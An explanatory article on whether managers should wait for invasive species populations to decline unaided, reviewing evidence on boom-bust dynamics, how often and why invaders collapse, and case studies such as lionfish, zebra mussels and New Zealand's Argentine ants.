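# Whether to wait for invasive populations to decline on their own

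## The choice between waiting and acting

An introduced species is one that people have carried, by accident or on purpose, outside its native range. Most introductions fail, but some produce an invasive population, meaning one that sustains itself, spreads and harms native wildlife, farming, human health or property. Some of these populations later shrink greatly, and a few disappear, without anyone trying to control them.

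Such declines give land and water managers a choice. They can pay to remove or hold back an invader now, or they can wait for its numbers to fall on their own. *Boom-bust dynamics in biological invasions* (Strayer, D'Antonio and colleagues, 2017) describes the idea that invaders surge and then fade as one of the most persistent in invasion biology, the study of introduced species, and traces it to Charles Elton's 1958 book. The review also cites a Dutch survey in which an overwhelming majority of respondents believed that nature tends to return to its original state after an invasion.

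### How an invasion unfolds

Ecologists divide an invasion into phases. Liebhold and Tobin use three: arrival, establishment and spread. Arrival mostly happens through trade and travel, as when insects cross an ocean in timber or mussels in a ship's ballast water. During establishment, the newcomers either form a self-sustaining population or die out, as most arriving species do. One reason, according to a report from the US National Academies, is that introduced species typically start as small populations, which can go extinct by chance. A single frost may kill all ten insects in a population, or the ten may scatter too widely to find mates. Even the most abundant invaders were commonly rare at first in their new ranges. Spread follows when an established population expands into new areas.

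A species that dies out before it establishes never formed an invasive population, so its disappearance is no reason to expect an established invader to decline. Popular accounts sometimes confuse failure to establish with decline after establishment.

Ecologists track a population using its growth rate, λ (lambda), the factor by which the population multiplies each year. The population grows if λ is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. If λ stays constant, a population that starts at N₀ individuals numbers N₀ × λᵗ after t years. A hundred plants with a λ of 1.5 become more than 5,700 in ten years; with a λ of 0.8, about eleven remain. In practice, λ falls as food or space runs short and varies with weather, disease and predators, so a population that grew fast last year may not do so next year.

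Boom and bust means a rapid rise to high numbers followed by a large, lasting fall. Strayer and colleagues distinguish a solitary boom and bust from a recurring one. In the solitary kind, numbers start at zero or low, sometimes for a long time, then climb quickly, drop quickly, and finally settle far below the peak or reach zero. In the recurring kind, the population recovers and booms again. The difference matters when deciding whether to wait, because a short run of counts can show one rise and one fall without showing which pattern they belong to. Simberloff and Gibbons (2004), in *Now you See Them, Now you don't!*, a review of crashes among established introduced species, suspected that several widely cited collapses were only temporary lows in a more or less regular cycle.

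There is no settled definition of how large a decline counts as a bust. Simberloff and Gibbons looked for cases in which numbers had apparently fallen by at least 90% in less than 30 years. In later work on introduced birds, discussed by Strayer and colleagues, Aagaard and Lockwood required the same decline within ten years of the peak. A population that only just meets the 30-year standard can have a constant λ of 0.93, a loss of about 7% a year, while the ten-year standard requires a λ of about 0.79, a loss of about 21% a year. Strayer and colleagues set no universal threshold because organisms such as trees and plankton grow and reproduce at such different rates, but they insist that each study state its own.

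The harm an invader does can also change independently of its numbers. Introduced zebra mussels in the Hudson River reduced the zooplankton (tiny drifting animals) and later had less of an effect, yet the mussels' density showed no correlation with the amount of zooplankton between 1993 and 2013. This was apparently because the size of the mussels changed. From here on, "spontaneous decline" means a fall in numbers that deliberate control did not cause. Disease, exhausted food or a rival species that arrived later may cause such a decline. The term excludes declines that people caused on purpose because, as Strayer and colleagues point out, these are not evidence that the invader would have gone away on its own.

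### What acting and waiting can mean

Control can aim for eradication, containment or suppression. Eradication is the removal of every individual from a defined area. Spending can largely stop once it succeeds, but a campaign that narrowly fails has little value. If a campaign kills 99% of 10,000 animals and the surviving population grows by 50% a year, it returns to its original size in under twelve years. Containment stops or slows spread into new areas but leaves the existing population in place. Suppression keeps numbers low through repeated control.

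The effort needed to suppress a population depends on λ. If a manager removes a share c of the population each year, and the survivors breed no faster than before, the population multiplies by λ × (1 − c). To keep it level, c has to equal 1 − 1/λ. With a λ of 1.5, the manager has to remove a third of the population every year for as long as the numbers are to be held down. Strayer and colleagues note that harvesting generally produces a bust only while it continues, and sometimes not even then. For one such failure, they cite a study of 15 years of netting introduced lake trout in Yellowstone Lake. Biological control, the release of a predator, parasite or disease of the invader, is a partial exception, because the released enemy may sustain itself and hold numbers down permanently.

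Which of these aims are feasible depends on when control begins. Early action is control that begins while a population is still small enough to eradicate or contain. Later, suppression may be the only feasible aim.

"Waiting" is just as loose a word, and people use it for at least three policies. One is to ignore the population, without counting it or deciding what would justify action. Another is monitored waiting, in which managers take no control action but measure the population and decide in advance what would trigger action. For example, the manager of a nature reserve with a small stand of an introduced shrub might count the stems every summer and commit to digging them out if the count rises two years running or if a seedling appears beyond the nearest stream. This plan depends on reliable counts and on having money for the digging when the trigger is met.

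Giving up is also different from waiting for a decline. When a population has grown too large or too widespread to remove, managers may reasonably stop trying and spend their budget elsewhere. That decision can be right even if the invader never declines, because managers base it on what they think control can still achieve. Giving up on a shrub that fills a whole region therefore needs quite a different justification from ignoring its first ten plants, though both mean doing nothing.

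### The case for restraint and the replies to it

Ken Thompson, a retired ecologist from the University of Sheffield who wrote *Where Do Camels Belong?* (2014), argues that invaders lose their advantage over time. As an invader and the species it competes with evolve, he told Thiele in the 2017 radio report *Should we ever leave invasives alone?*, "this apparent superiority slowly begins to decline". He thinks garlic mustard, a European plant that has spread through forests in the north-eastern United States, will probably be no more of a problem there in a century than it is in Britain. He also doubts that the invader is usually the underlying problem, arguing that people have altered habitats so much that the native species may no longer be the best suited to them.

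Thompson also argues that control methods such as herbicide spraying often do more damage than the species they target. This argument does not depend on invasive populations declining on their own. *‘Where Do Camels Belong?’ explores invasive species*, a Science News review of his book, recounts the case of spotted knapweed, a plant that reached the United States in the late 1800s. Managers released European flies to attack it. Deer mice ate the flies and multiplied, and the larger mouse population ate the seeds of native plants, while the knapweed kept blooming. Thompson accepts that Guam would be better off without brown tree snakes and Australia without cane toads, but he asks that people establish whether a species is really to blame before they pay to remove it.

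The journalist Fred Pearce makes a broader claim in *The New Wild* (2015). He acknowledges that there are horror stories, but holds that introduced species mostly "swiftly die out or settle down and become model eco-citizens", so he finds the case for keeping them out increasingly weak. The quoted phrase appears in Penguin Random House's description of the book, and Strayer and colleagues quote it as his. The claim covers tens of thousands of introduced species, including the many that never established, and a species can settle down without declining. The claim could be true of introductions as a whole and still be a poor guide to the minority that have already become invasive.

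Mark Davis, a plant ecologist at Macalester College in Minnesota, is the most guarded of the three. In a 2011 *Scientific American* interview, "A Friend to Aliens", he asked ecologists to separate harm from change. If an introduced plant makes a native one less common, he regards that as a change some people dislike, and he objects to spending scarce public money on what he calls personal preference. He said people should "learn to live with" species that do no real damage. Such species are not invasive by the definition used here, so part of his disagreement with other ecologists is over which populations count as invasive.

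Davis also expects declines. He cites research in which pathogens that attack an invasive plant build up in the soil the longer the plant has been in an area, reducing its abundance. An abundant species will therefore not necessarily remain abundant. But where a species causes great economic or health harm, he says "we can't wait around" for natural processes to reduce its numbers. He also supports spending to protect oceanic islands and lakes, where introduced predators and diseases have caused extinctions because their victims had no refuge. When the interviewer pointed out that the brown tree snake had wiped out ten bird species on Guam, Davis agreed that the damage was irreversible.

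Simberloff and Gibbons, by contrast, conclude that the possibility of a collapse does not justify a do-nothing approach, except for the few species in which observers have repeatedly seen spontaneous collapse. They accept that large invasive populations occasionally collapse, sometimes for unknown reasons. They name two species that seem to qualify for the exception. The giant African snail, *Achatina fulica*, tends to expand rapidly and then decline rapidly, perhaps because of disease. Canadian pondweed, *Elodea canadensis*, does the same for reasons nobody has explained. On their view, then, even an unexplained decline can support a forecast if it has happened often enough in the same species. Even then, they warn that the damage done before the crash may outlast it.

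Strayer and colleagues are less sure than Simberloff and Gibbons that declines are a minor phenomenon. They report that specialists contradict one another, with Mark Williamson calling boom and bust "not common" in 1996 and Davis calling decline after dominance a "common dynamic" in 2009, and they think the available studies are too few and too unrepresentative to show who is right. They argue against waiting because of this uncertainty. Many different causes can produce the same rise and fall, some of them local or temporary, so a manager cannot predict a population's future from the curve alone. Ecologists also usually cannot demonstrate a bust until several years after it has happened. Strayer and colleagues write that, until ecologists have better long-term data, it is "particularly unwise" to do nothing on the assumption that troublesome species will soon go away.

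A conference abstract by five of the same authors, *Can we trust that they will bust?* (von Schmalensee, Jarić and colleagues, 2017), is blunter. It calls boom and bust "rather rare" and says that exceptional cases should not be an excuse for leaving invaders unmanaged. The wider disagreement over how many introduced species are a problem has continued. Simberloff and colleagues (2024), in *BioScience*, describe a gradual shift among invasion biologists from believing that very few are problematic to believing that substantial numbers are, and say that research on most species is still insufficient.

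The two camps disagree less than their titles suggest. Davis would intervene against a serious pest, and Simberloff and Gibbons would accept that a species with a record of collapsing might be left alone. They differ most over the ordinary case, an invader whose harm is moderate or disputed and whose future nobody knows. Davis wants good evidence of harm before society pays for control, while Simberloff and Gibbons want good evidence that the population will crash before anyone decides to wait.

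The decline of Argentine ants in New Zealand quickly led to a dispute about policy. *Populations of invasive ants die out naturally* (2011) reported research led by Meghan Cooling and Phil Lester at Victoria University, who found that large infestations, many covering several hectares, often collapsed 10 to 20 years after arrival. Earlier forecasts had put the ant's cost to the country at up to NZ$68 million a year, so the potential saving was large. But according to RNZ's *Research shows invasive ant populations often die out* (2011), the researchers warned that it was too early to abandon eradication and leave the ants to die out on their own.

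Ward, another New Zealand scientist, doubted that all the ants had gone. In Landcare Research's *Invasive ants not dying out, just moving on*, he said that current search methods had only a 50–60% chance of finding the ants where they were present, and that householders and pest-control companies had probably cleared some of the sites. He called the idea of waiting one or two decades for the ants to vanish dangerous. If he is right, searchers missed the ants at some of the sites where collapses were recorded and people had killed them at others, so those collapses were not spontaneous declines.

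### The argument for waiting in five premises

None of these writers sets out the case for waiting as a formal argument, but most versions of it lean on some or all of the following claims:

1. Spontaneous declines are common among invasive populations.
2. One will happen in the population at hand.
3. It will come soon enough.
4. The harm until then is tolerable.
5. Acting would cost more than it saves, or would itself do harm.

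A high rate of decline among invaders in general does not guarantee a decline in the population a manager is responsible for. Even if nine invaders in ten collapsed, the one in the manager's reserve might not. Conversely, declines could be rare overall but likely for a species such as Canadian pondweed, which has collapsed repeatedly. Someone who rejects the claim that declines are common may therefore still have reason to expect one in a given lake.

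Even a decline that is certain may come too late to prevent changes that lower numbers cannot undo, such as the loss of a native species or the population growing too large to eradicate. Forecasts of the wait range from 10 to 20 years for the ants to a century for garlic mustard. An unchecked population that grows by 50% a year (λ = 1.5) increases about 58-fold in ten years, so even during the shorter wait, a patch that volunteers could clear in a weekend can grow too large for them to do so.

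How much harm is tolerable depends partly on the facts and partly on who bears it. If the ants had cost New Zealand the full NZ$68 million every year, the total would have been NZ$680 million over 10 years or NZ$1.36 billion over 20. That annual figure is the top of the forecast, and the true cost could have been far lower. Still, a later decline in the ants would not have made up for the crops that farmers had already lost. Davis's distinction between harm and change also matters, because people who accept the same forecast but disagree about whether a scarcer wildflower is a loss will disagree about how long it is acceptable to wait.

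The claim about the harm done by control is the least connected to the other four. Thompson's objection to herbicides would be just as strong if no invader had ever declined, and where control does more damage than the invader, managers should hold off whatever they expect the population to do. But their reason for waiting would be that the available control is bad, and a better method would give them reason to reconsider. The other four claims can all be true even when waiting is the wrong choice. If an invader consists of a dozen plants in one ditch, and an afternoon's digging would remove them without harming anything else, it is better to dig them up, even if the manager is sure they would die out in ten years.

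## How often invaders decline unaided

The first claim in the argument for waiting is that spontaneous declines are common. Testing it means taking a set of established invasive populations, chosen without regard to their later fate, and measuring what proportion fell by a stated amount within a stated time. Suitable records are scarce. Oro and Tirabassi (2026), in *Stochastic colonization, transient and boom–bust dynamics shape invasions by native taxa*, still describe the frequency of boom and bust as little known. Available estimates range from "minor" to 77%, largely because researchers counted different things.

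### Surveys of introduced species

Simberloff and Gibbons based their 2004 review on individual crashes. They counted a population as having crashed if observers believed it had fallen by at least 90%, which is a looser test than requiring a full series of counts. They concluded that "spontaneous population crashes are a minor phenomenon in invasion biology", but lamented the shortage of reliable long-term data.

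That verdict is a judgement rather than a calculated rate, because nobody knew how many established populations had not crashed. It also depends on a narrow meaning of "spontaneous". Simberloff and Gibbons discounted several apparently spontaneous crashes because competitors that people introduced later had probably caused them. The definition used here would include those crashes, though they may bring little relief. For example, quagga mussels displaced the earlier zebra mussels in much of the North American Great Lakes, but Strayer and colleagues report that the combined mussel population and its effects grew enormously.

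Aagaard and Lockwood (2016) looked for collapses among 68 established populations of introduced birds in Hawaii, Puerto Rico, Los Angeles and Miami, rather than starting with populations known to have collapsed. Their data came from the Audubon Christmas Bird Count, in which observers spend one day recording every bird they see or hear inside a circle 15 miles across. They defined a collapse as a fall of at least 90% within ten years that lasted three years or more. They excluded records shorter than ten years and declines that hunting or management might have caused.

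| Introduced bird populations | Number | Share of the 68 |
|---|---|---|
| Established at the four locations | 68 | 100% |
| Declined at some point and met the other requirements | 44 | 65% |
| Fell by at least 90% at least once | 35 | 51% |
| Fell that far in under ten years | 24 | 35% |
| Also stayed down for three years or more | 16 | 24% |
| Stayed down until the record ended | 6 | 9% |

The 16 populations that collapsed make up 24% of all the populations, or 36% of the 44 that remained in the analysis. The 24% is the better guide for a manager whose invader is still growing, because the 36% leaves out populations that never declined. The 24% may be slightly low, since some of the excluded populations could have collapsed too.

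On average, the collapses took just under four years and removed 99.8% of the birds in the counts. The populations stayed collapsed for about seven years on average within the available records. Four of the 16 later recovered past the threshold, and another six partly recovered before dying out or declining again.

Some of these birds had never been abundant. The yellow-faced grassquit in Hawaii collapsed from a maximum of 0.06 birds per party-hour, or about one bird for every 17 hours a group spent searching. The common myna, also in Hawaii, fell from 135 birds per party-hour. Both count equally towards the 24%, although only the myna had boomed in the usual sense.

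Most of the sample also came from islands. In Hawaii and Puerto Rico, 14 of the 34 analysed populations collapsed (41%), compared with two of the ten in Los Angeles and Miami (20%). The numbers are small, and in Aagaard and Lockwood's statistical model, location explained little of the variation in how severe and fast the declines were. But collapses may still be more likely in small, isolated places. Strayer and colleagues suggest that an invader there is more likely to run out of food or space and has fewer chances to relieve crowding by moving away. Simberloff and Gibbons add that a population on a small island may never recover from a crash, whereas one on a mainland might go through another boom.

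Aagaard and Lockwood found that ten of the 28 introduced bird populations they analysed in Hawaii had collapsed (36%), compared with three of 12 declining native populations (25%) under the same definition. They concluded that introduced birds there collapse about as often as native birds. If so, the collapse of an introduced population is not evidence that the ecosystem is rejecting it.

### Native birds in restored wetlands

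Oro and Tirabassi studied a case in which all the colonists were native. Drainage, hunting and pollution had left the coastal wetlands of Spain's Valencia region with only a few generalist waterbirds. From the late 1980s, legal protection improved the water and tightened limits on hunting, and other native species moved back in. Field staff counted the breeding pairs of 47 species in 53 wetlands from 1984 to 2023, producing 640 series of counts, each for one species in one wetland.

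The researchers classified only the 102 series in which the counts totalled more than 1,000 breeding females over the 40 years, or more than 25 a year on average. They smoothed each series with a three-year running average. An algorithm then started a new "regime" wherever the next six years differed from the current average by more than chance would readily explain. This reduced each series to a short list of averages. If the averages rose to a single peak and then fell, Oro and Tirabassi called the series a single boom and bust.

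By that test, 62% of the series showed a single boom and bust and 15% showed several. Another 15% only rose, 7% only declined, and the rest fitted no pattern. In total, 77% boomed and busted, but the test sets no minimum size for the fall. A species with regimes averaging 20, then 60, then 45 pairs would count as a boom and bust, although it ended with more than twice as many pairs as it started with.

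Oro and Tirabassi therefore also applied a stricter definition. The population had to start in a period averaging fewer than ten a year, reach one averaging more than 50, and finish at less than half its peak. Only 13 of the 102 series passed. This definition is still much more lenient than the 90% rule. A species that fell from 200 pairs to 90 would pass, whereas Simberloff and Gibbons would have required a fall to 20 or fewer.

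This classification excludes the other 538 series, which cover scarcer birds. Most of them recorded brief visits, and the average stay was 4.3 years. Counting them as busts would confuse failure to establish with decline after establishment, and it would sharply raise the total.

Results for native birds may apply only partly to invaders. Oro and Tirabassi argue that, within a single wetland, recolonisation resembles an invasion because the newcomers multiply in nearly empty habitat, but they accept that the two differ on a larger scale. The returning birds came from populations elsewhere in Europe and had a long evolutionary history with many of the species they met. They could also leave easily. Slender-billed gulls alternated between two wetlands 20 km apart, so a bust at one could coincide with a boom at the other. The researchers found no other clear case of this among the abundant species,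 but some birds may have left the study area altogether.

Hunting may also have contributed to some of the declines. It continues in the region, and ducks and coots, the birds most exposed to it, declined the most. The study is good evidence that a population can boom and bust without being foreign to a place, but it doesn't measure how often introduced plants, insects or mammals decline unaided.

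### Busts that are only noise

Most researchers who have measured the size of a bust have compared the highest count with a later low one. This method can make a steady population appear to be collapsing.

Suppose a lake holds exactly 100 introduced fish every year for ten years, but the yearly survey is sometimes too high and sometimes too low. The estimates are 92, 110, 74, 151, 83, 118, 104, 60, 97 and 111. From the peak of 151 in the fourth year to the later low of 60 in the eighth, the population appears to have fallen by 60%, even though the first five estimates average 102 and the last five average 98.

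The error comes from comparing the highest count with the lowest. The highest is likely to come from a year in which the survey overestimated the population, and the lowest from a year in which it underestimated it, so both mistakes add to the apparent fall. Averaging over three years at a time reduces the error but doesn't remove it. In the example, the highest three-year average is 117 and the lowest after it is 87, an apparent fall of 26%.

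Strayer and colleagues tested the method on simulated populations whose true course they knew. In the standard run, the population grew, then lost half its numbers from the tenth year, and they followed it for 30 years after its peak. The counts had random errors with a standard deviation of 30% of the mean, which they smoothed with three-year averages. They then varied the amount of noise, the length of the record and the size of the bust, and included populations with no bust.

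The peak-to-trough measure often found busts in populations that had none, especially when the counts were noisy. It was accurate only with the steadiest counts, the longest records and the most severe real declines. Strayer and colleagues think it likely that some published busts are exaggerated or never happened.

A 90% threshold gives some protection against mistaking missed animals for a real decline. In the lake, a survey that once recorded 151 fish would later have to record 15 or fewer. The protection is weaker for scarce animals, because missing a few of them can bring a count to zero. If observers find one bird a year on average, and their finds are independent, they will find none in about 37% of years. Over 20 years, the chance of at least one run of three years without a find is close to a half, even if the number of birds never changes.

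Aagaard and Lockwood guarded against this by simulating, for each population, a very large number of histories that could have produced the recorded counts, and calculating the share that contained a collapse. That share was above 90% for 15 of the 16 populations they counted as collapsed. For the red-whiskered bulbul in Hawaii it was only about 15%, so that collapse may well not have happened. Excluding it would lower the overall rate of collapse only from 24% to 22%.

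The algorithm that Oro and Tirabassi used also has a better record than the peak-to-trough measure. When Strayer and colleagues tested this type of method on their simulations, it rarely reported a bust in a population that was not declining. But it typically dated a bust that began in year 10 to year 14 or 15.

### Populations studied because they fell

Even accurate counts would exaggerate how often invaders decline if ecologists were more likely to publish papers on populations that had crashed. For example, if 100 of 1,000 invasive populations crashed, and ecologists published papers on 50 of those and 50 of the other 900, readers would see a crash rate of 50% when the true rate was 10%.

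Strayer and colleagues reviewed 56 papers on boom and bust in non-native populations. Because all the papers were about boom and bust, they cannot show how common it is. Researchers have used the term loosely. In 23 of the papers, they based the claim on a narrative, without a numerical criterion. Of the 29 papers that gave the size of a decline, 13 reported less than 90%. Of the 54 with a known length of study, 22 covered ten years or less. The best-documented cause of the busts was deliberate human control, so some of the declines were not spontaneous.

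Dramatic declines also draw attention when numbers are lowest, so a list of crashes based only on low counts can include populations that may later recover. *Precipitous Declines in Northern Gulf of Mexico Invasive Lionfish Populations* describes a decline in lionfish, an introduced predatory fish, after an ulcerative skin disease appeared. By autumn 2018, the mix of sizes and the proportion of young fish had returned to about their 2014 levels, before the decline. The researchers saw this as a possible first sign of recovery and thought a single, permanent crash unlikely.

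Records can also understate how often invaders decline. People may stop counting a pest once it stops bothering them, so its decline goes unrecorded. Records also end before some populations have had time to decline. *Dynamics of Marenzelleria spp. Biomass and Environmental Variability* describes boom and bust as the generally accepted pattern for introduced species, but with numerous exceptions. One is *Cercopagis pengoi*, a small crustacean that has remained abundant in the eastern Gulf of Finland since the late 1990s. *Marenzelleria* worms, also introduced, reached the Baltic by 1985 but did not increase markedly in most areas until the mid-2000s. A survey that ended in 1995 would have missed the worms' boom, and the crustacean may still decline. The share of invaders that have declined so far is therefore lower than the share that eventually will, but nobody knows by how much.

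### A starting probability for one population

A manager dealing with a single invader can use the past frequency of decline as a starting probability if the populations it was measured in, called the reference class, resemble the invader's. The 77% from the Spanish wetlands is a poor guide to invaders because it comes from native birds and includes small declines. The stricter 13% excludes some of the small declines but still comes from native birds.

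For an introduced bird on a Pacific or Caribbean island, Aagaard and Lockwood's 24% is a reasonable starting estimate of the chance of collapse. A lower estimate is appropriate if only a lasting collapse would help, since only six of the 68 populations (9%) stayed below the threshold from their collapse to the end of the record. The estimate might be lower still for a dove, since none of the five pigeon and dove populations collapsed.

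Each such refinement makes the group more similar to the manager's population but also smaller. Seven of the introduced bird species had populations in more than one location. Three collapsed nowhere, two collapsed everywhere and two collapsed in one place but not another. Five of the seven were therefore consistent, but this is only weak evidence that a species' record elsewhere is informative, because three or four would have been consistent if every population had had a 36% chance of collapsing. Oro and Tirabassi trained a model that used the wetland, the type of bird, its diet and other traits to predict which series had a single boom and bust. It similarly did only somewhat better than chance, being right 71% of the time when chance would give 62%.

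None of these surveys supplies a usable rate for an introduced shrub, mussel or ant. Some forecasters leave out the bust altogether. *Projecting future damage costs of non‐native species* acknowledges that boom and bust happens "in some cases", but approximates an invasion by a curve that rises and then levels off. That is a sensible default when nothing more is known about the species. A manager who wants to allow for a collapse could assume a 5% chance of one, then 25%, and see whether the choice between waiting and acting changes. This tests whether the decision depends on the unknown rate, though neither figure is an estimate for shrubs or mussels. If waiting makes sense only when a lasting collapse is more likely than not, the surveys of introduced species do not support it. Canadian pondweed and the few other species with a record of repeated collapse are exceptions.

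The time period matters as much as the comparison group. The 24% is the share of populations that collapsed at any time in their records, but a manager usually needs to know the chance of a collapse in the next few years. If a quarter of populations collapse at some point in 30 years, and the risk is the same every year, the chance of a collapse is just under 1% in any one year and a little under 5% over the next five years.

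## Whether a decline can be foreseen and will last

A low overall chance of decline would matter less if managers could tell which invaders were about to decline. They would have to identify the cause at work in their own population and measure it before the numbers dropped. They would also need to know whether the decline would last. Strayer and colleagues describe nine possible causes of boom and bust, and think it would be unusual for an invader to be subject to only one. In the papers they reviewed, researchers often assumed a cause without demonstrating it.

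### Enemies catch up

Ecologists probably attribute busts to natural enemies more often than to anything else. An introduced species tends to leave behind many of the predators, parasites and diseases of its native range, which can help it multiply. Later, some of those enemies arrive, or local ones adapt to it. *Precipitous Declines in Northern Gulf of Mexico Invasive Lionfish Populations* gives the example of the round goby, a small European fish. One year after gobies became established in the Great Lakes, they carried far fewer parasites than gobies in their native range, but 15 years later they carried about as many.

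An invasive population can stay the same size even when its enemies kill more of it. In the Hudson River, the yearly mortality of zebra mussels rose from 46% to more than 99% over the first 20 years of the invasion, partly because native blue crabs were eating more of them. According to Strayer and colleagues, this had no effect on the number of mussels in the river, because enough young ones settled each year to replace the dead.

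A population's λ is the share of animals that survive the year plus the number of new animals added for each one present at the start. The population holds steady when λ is 1. When 54% of the mussels survived, that took 0.46 new mussels per mussel, and when fewer than 1% survived, it took about 0.99. Survival had fallen more than fiftyfold, but the mussels needed to add only about twice as many young to make up for it. A forecast based on deaths alone would have predicted a crash that did not happen.

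Measuring deaths alone is therefore not enough. A manager could instead use cages to keep predators out of part of the habitat and compare population growth inside and outside them. Strayer and colleagues suggest repeating such experiments over the years to detect a critical change in predation. The crabs may also have reduced the harm done by the Hudson mussels without reducing their numbers. Mussels that die young never grow large, which would fit the mussels' weaker effect on zooplankton in later years.

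Strayer and colleagues think busts caused by enemies are likely to be long-lasting. Disease may be less dependable. Myxoma virus in the 1950s and rabbit haemorrhagic disease virus in 1995 each cut the density of Australia's introduced rabbits by more than 90%. Each time, the rabbits and the virus evolved in response to each other, and the rabbits recovered. These declines were not spontaneous, since people used both viruses as control agents, but a disease that arrives by itself could become less effective in the same way.

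### Lionfish in the Gulf of Mexico

Fishers first reported lionfish with deep skin ulcers in the northern Gulf of Mexico in August 2017. That month, 395 of 988 fish examined (40%) had ulcers. The proportion dropped to 14% in December and stayed below 3% from January to October 2018.

The researchers counted lionfish with an underwater vehicle. On crowded artificial reefs off Okaloosa County, Florida, the average density fell from 27 fish per 100 square metres in October 2016 to 6 in October 2018, a drop of 79%. Off neighbouring Escambia County, it fell from almost 32 in November 2017 to 7 in December 2018, a drop of 77%. Natural reefs started with far fewer lionfish, but density there fell by 75%. These steep declines all fall short of the 90% that Simberloff and Gibbons looked for.

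Young fish had also become scarce. Fish less than a year old made up 39% of the lionfish that divers speared in May 2014, but only 6% in May 2018. By October 2018 their share was back to 17%, compared with 12% in October 2014. Catches did not immediately recover. Teams in the region's spearfishing tournaments took an average of 25 lionfish per reef in 2017, 14 in 2018 and 9 in 2019. New recruits take time to grow and breed, so the poor catches in 2019 are compatible with either a lasting bust or the start of a second boom.

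Someone checking lionfish for ulcers in August 2017 would have had a few months' warning, since densities began to fall late that year, but the warning would have been hard to interpret. Pathologists had not identified an infectious cause, and nobody knew how many ulcerated fish died. Three hurricanes had also crossed the northern Gulf in 2017, and one of them, Irma, brought up water that cooled the seabed by more than 11°C. Fishing is a less likely explanation for the decline. Commercial landings rose about eightfold between 2015 and 2017, but by an earlier estimate, catches would have to rise about a hundredfold to reduce the region's lionfish substantially.

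The pattern of the decline is a reason to doubt that it will last. Lionfish density fell most where the fish were most crowded, and by the end of 2018 those reefs held about as many lionfish as reefs that divers had partly cleared in earlier years. If the disease spreads best at high density, it will spread less easily as density falls. Larvae from elsewhere can also repopulate a reef, so a manager with one reef might see lionfish return even if every lionfish on it had died.

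### A later invader takes over

Some declines are fairly easy to foresee but bring little relief, because another invader takes over. Zebra mussels disperse more readily than quagga mussels, so they usually reach a lake first. Quagga mussels typically compete better and often displace zebra mussels within a few years of arriving. A manager whose lake has only zebra mussels can watch for quaggas in connected waters and, if they turn up, reasonably expect the zebra mussels to decline.

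In the Great Lakes, total mussel numbers and the harm they did still grew. If zebra mussels drop from 1,000 per square metre to 100 while quagga mussels rise from none to 4,000, a manager who counts only zebra mussels will record a 90% decline in a lake that now has about four times as many mussels. To avoid this, a survey has to cover every species that does the same kind of damage, or measure the damage itself.

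The zebra mussels' decline may last as long as the quaggas remain, though the harm continues as well. Similar takeovers have occurred among introduced plants, insects, crustaceans and rats. Strayer and colleagues suggest that such takeovers may become frequent if good dispersers are generally poor competitors, because slower-spreading invaders would then be likely to displace faster ones. This would make spontaneous declines more common, but it wouldn't strengthen the case for waiting.

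### The invader spoils its own habitat

An invader can also use up what it lives on, or change its surroundings until they no longer suit it. In the Yangtze estuary, smooth cordgrass, an introduced marsh plant, spread for five years and then declined. The plants had trapped sediment, raising the ground so that the tide covered it for less time, and dead stems had built up. In parts of north-eastern North America, invading earthworm populations may multiply rapidly and then collapse as they eat the leaf litter accumulated on the forest floor.

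These changes are slow and often visible. A manager could measure the depth of the litter, or the height of the mud relative to the tides, every year and estimate when conditions would turn against the invader. Few other causes give such a long warning. According to Strayer and colleagues, the resulting bust is usually solitary, although cordgrass might still spread onto lower mud nearby while the original stand thins. Another invader may also benefit. In Iceland, the introduced Nootka lupin adds nitrogen to the soil, and cow parsley, another introduced plant that needs rich soil, can then replace it.

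A decline caused by overcrowding is less likely to last if food recovers once there are fewer animals. A population can overshoot what its habitat supports because its growth responds to crowding after a delay. In one standard model, λ over the coming year is e^(2.6 × (1 − N/1,000)), where N is the current number of animals and 1,000 is the number the habitat can sustain. A population that starts at 50 then goes to 591, 1,712, 269, 1,800 and 225. If counting stops at 269, the population has just lost 84% of its animals and looks like a boom and bust. A year later it reaches 1,800, its highest number yet, although neither the habitat nor the animals' biology has changed.

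Plant succession can produce another misleading decline. Many introduced plants thrive on disturbed ground and decline as taller or slower-growing species take over. The decline may last on that plot, but the invader can become abundant again wherever the ground is next disturbed, so a manager needs records from the whole landscape.

### Genetic weakness and human control

Many invasions begin with a few individuals and therefore little genetic variation. Such a population may do well at first and then collapse when it meets a new disease or extreme weather. The effects of inbreeding can also take generations to appear. Researchers who studied the decline of European blackberry in Australia believed that low genetic variation and the plant's ability to set seed without fertilisation had contributed to it.

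Researchers can measure genetic variation long before any decline, but it is a weak predictor of one. Some invaders with very little variation have been highly successful, and Strayer and colleagues cite work on Japanese knotweed in the British Isles as an example. Low variation makes a population more vulnerable to certain shocks, but it does not determine whether or when one will occur. Later introductions can bring in new genes, though in some cases the mixing reduces the population's fitness.

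If people may have caused a decline, the most useful evidence is a record of what they did. Numbers will usually recover once control stops, unless the control was biological. People can also reduce an invader unintentionally. Strayer and colleagues cite signal crayfish, which people eat, as an example of overharvesting, and some populations of the species in southern Finland have crashed. A manager who mistakes the effect of trapping for a natural decline may stop the trapping and allow the invader to recover.

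### Invasive ants

Ants offer some of the best evidence for expecting a collapse. *Evolution of prudent predation in complex food webs* describes a New Zealand study of 150 sites with recorded Argentine ants, which had disappeared from 40% of them. Many surviving populations had shrunk from numerous nests spread over several hectares to one or two nests. Cooling's thesis, *Variation in the Persistence and Effects of Argentine Ants*, puts the average survival time at 14.1 years (95% confidence interval 12.9 to 15.3). In Auckland, ant communities at formerly invaded sites were indistinguishable from those at sites Argentine ants had never invaded, so at least some of the damage seems to have been reversible.

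The team suspected that disease caused the collapses but had not shown this. *Populations of invasive ants die out naturally* reports genetic evidence that the ants had come via Australia and probably descended from a single nest. Ants from different areas also cooperated as one "supercolony", in which workers accept ants from other nests. Their shared ancestry and cooperation could both help a disease to spread. Populations lasted a few years longer in warmer, drier places, although Cooling told Live Science in *Invasive Ants Wave White Flag in New Zealand* that rainfall's role remained unclear.

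Ward's objection about detection is serious because missed ants could account for all the reported losses. If searchers had a 60% chance of finding ants where they were present, and looked once at each of 150 occupied sites, they would miss them at 60 sites on average. That is 40%, the same as the share of populations reported lost. However, missed ants would not easily explain why so many surviving colonies had shrunk. A dwindling colony is also harder to find than a thriving one, so decline itself could cause some of the poor detection. Repeat visits would help, since three independent searches, each with a 60% chance of finding the ants, would miss a surviving population only about 6% of the time.

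Ward also pointed out, in the statement from Landcare Research, that nests and trails often move as local conditions change. In *Historical resurvey indicates no decline in Argentine ant site occupancy*, Menke and Holway (2020) returned to 145 places in California that researchers had searched 12 to 14 years earlier. The share with Argentine ants had fallen from 85% to 79%. But when they searched farther out from urban sites where the ants seemed to have gone, they found ants near most of them, on average about 80 metres from the original point. Dry ground or household pesticides may have caused these short moves.

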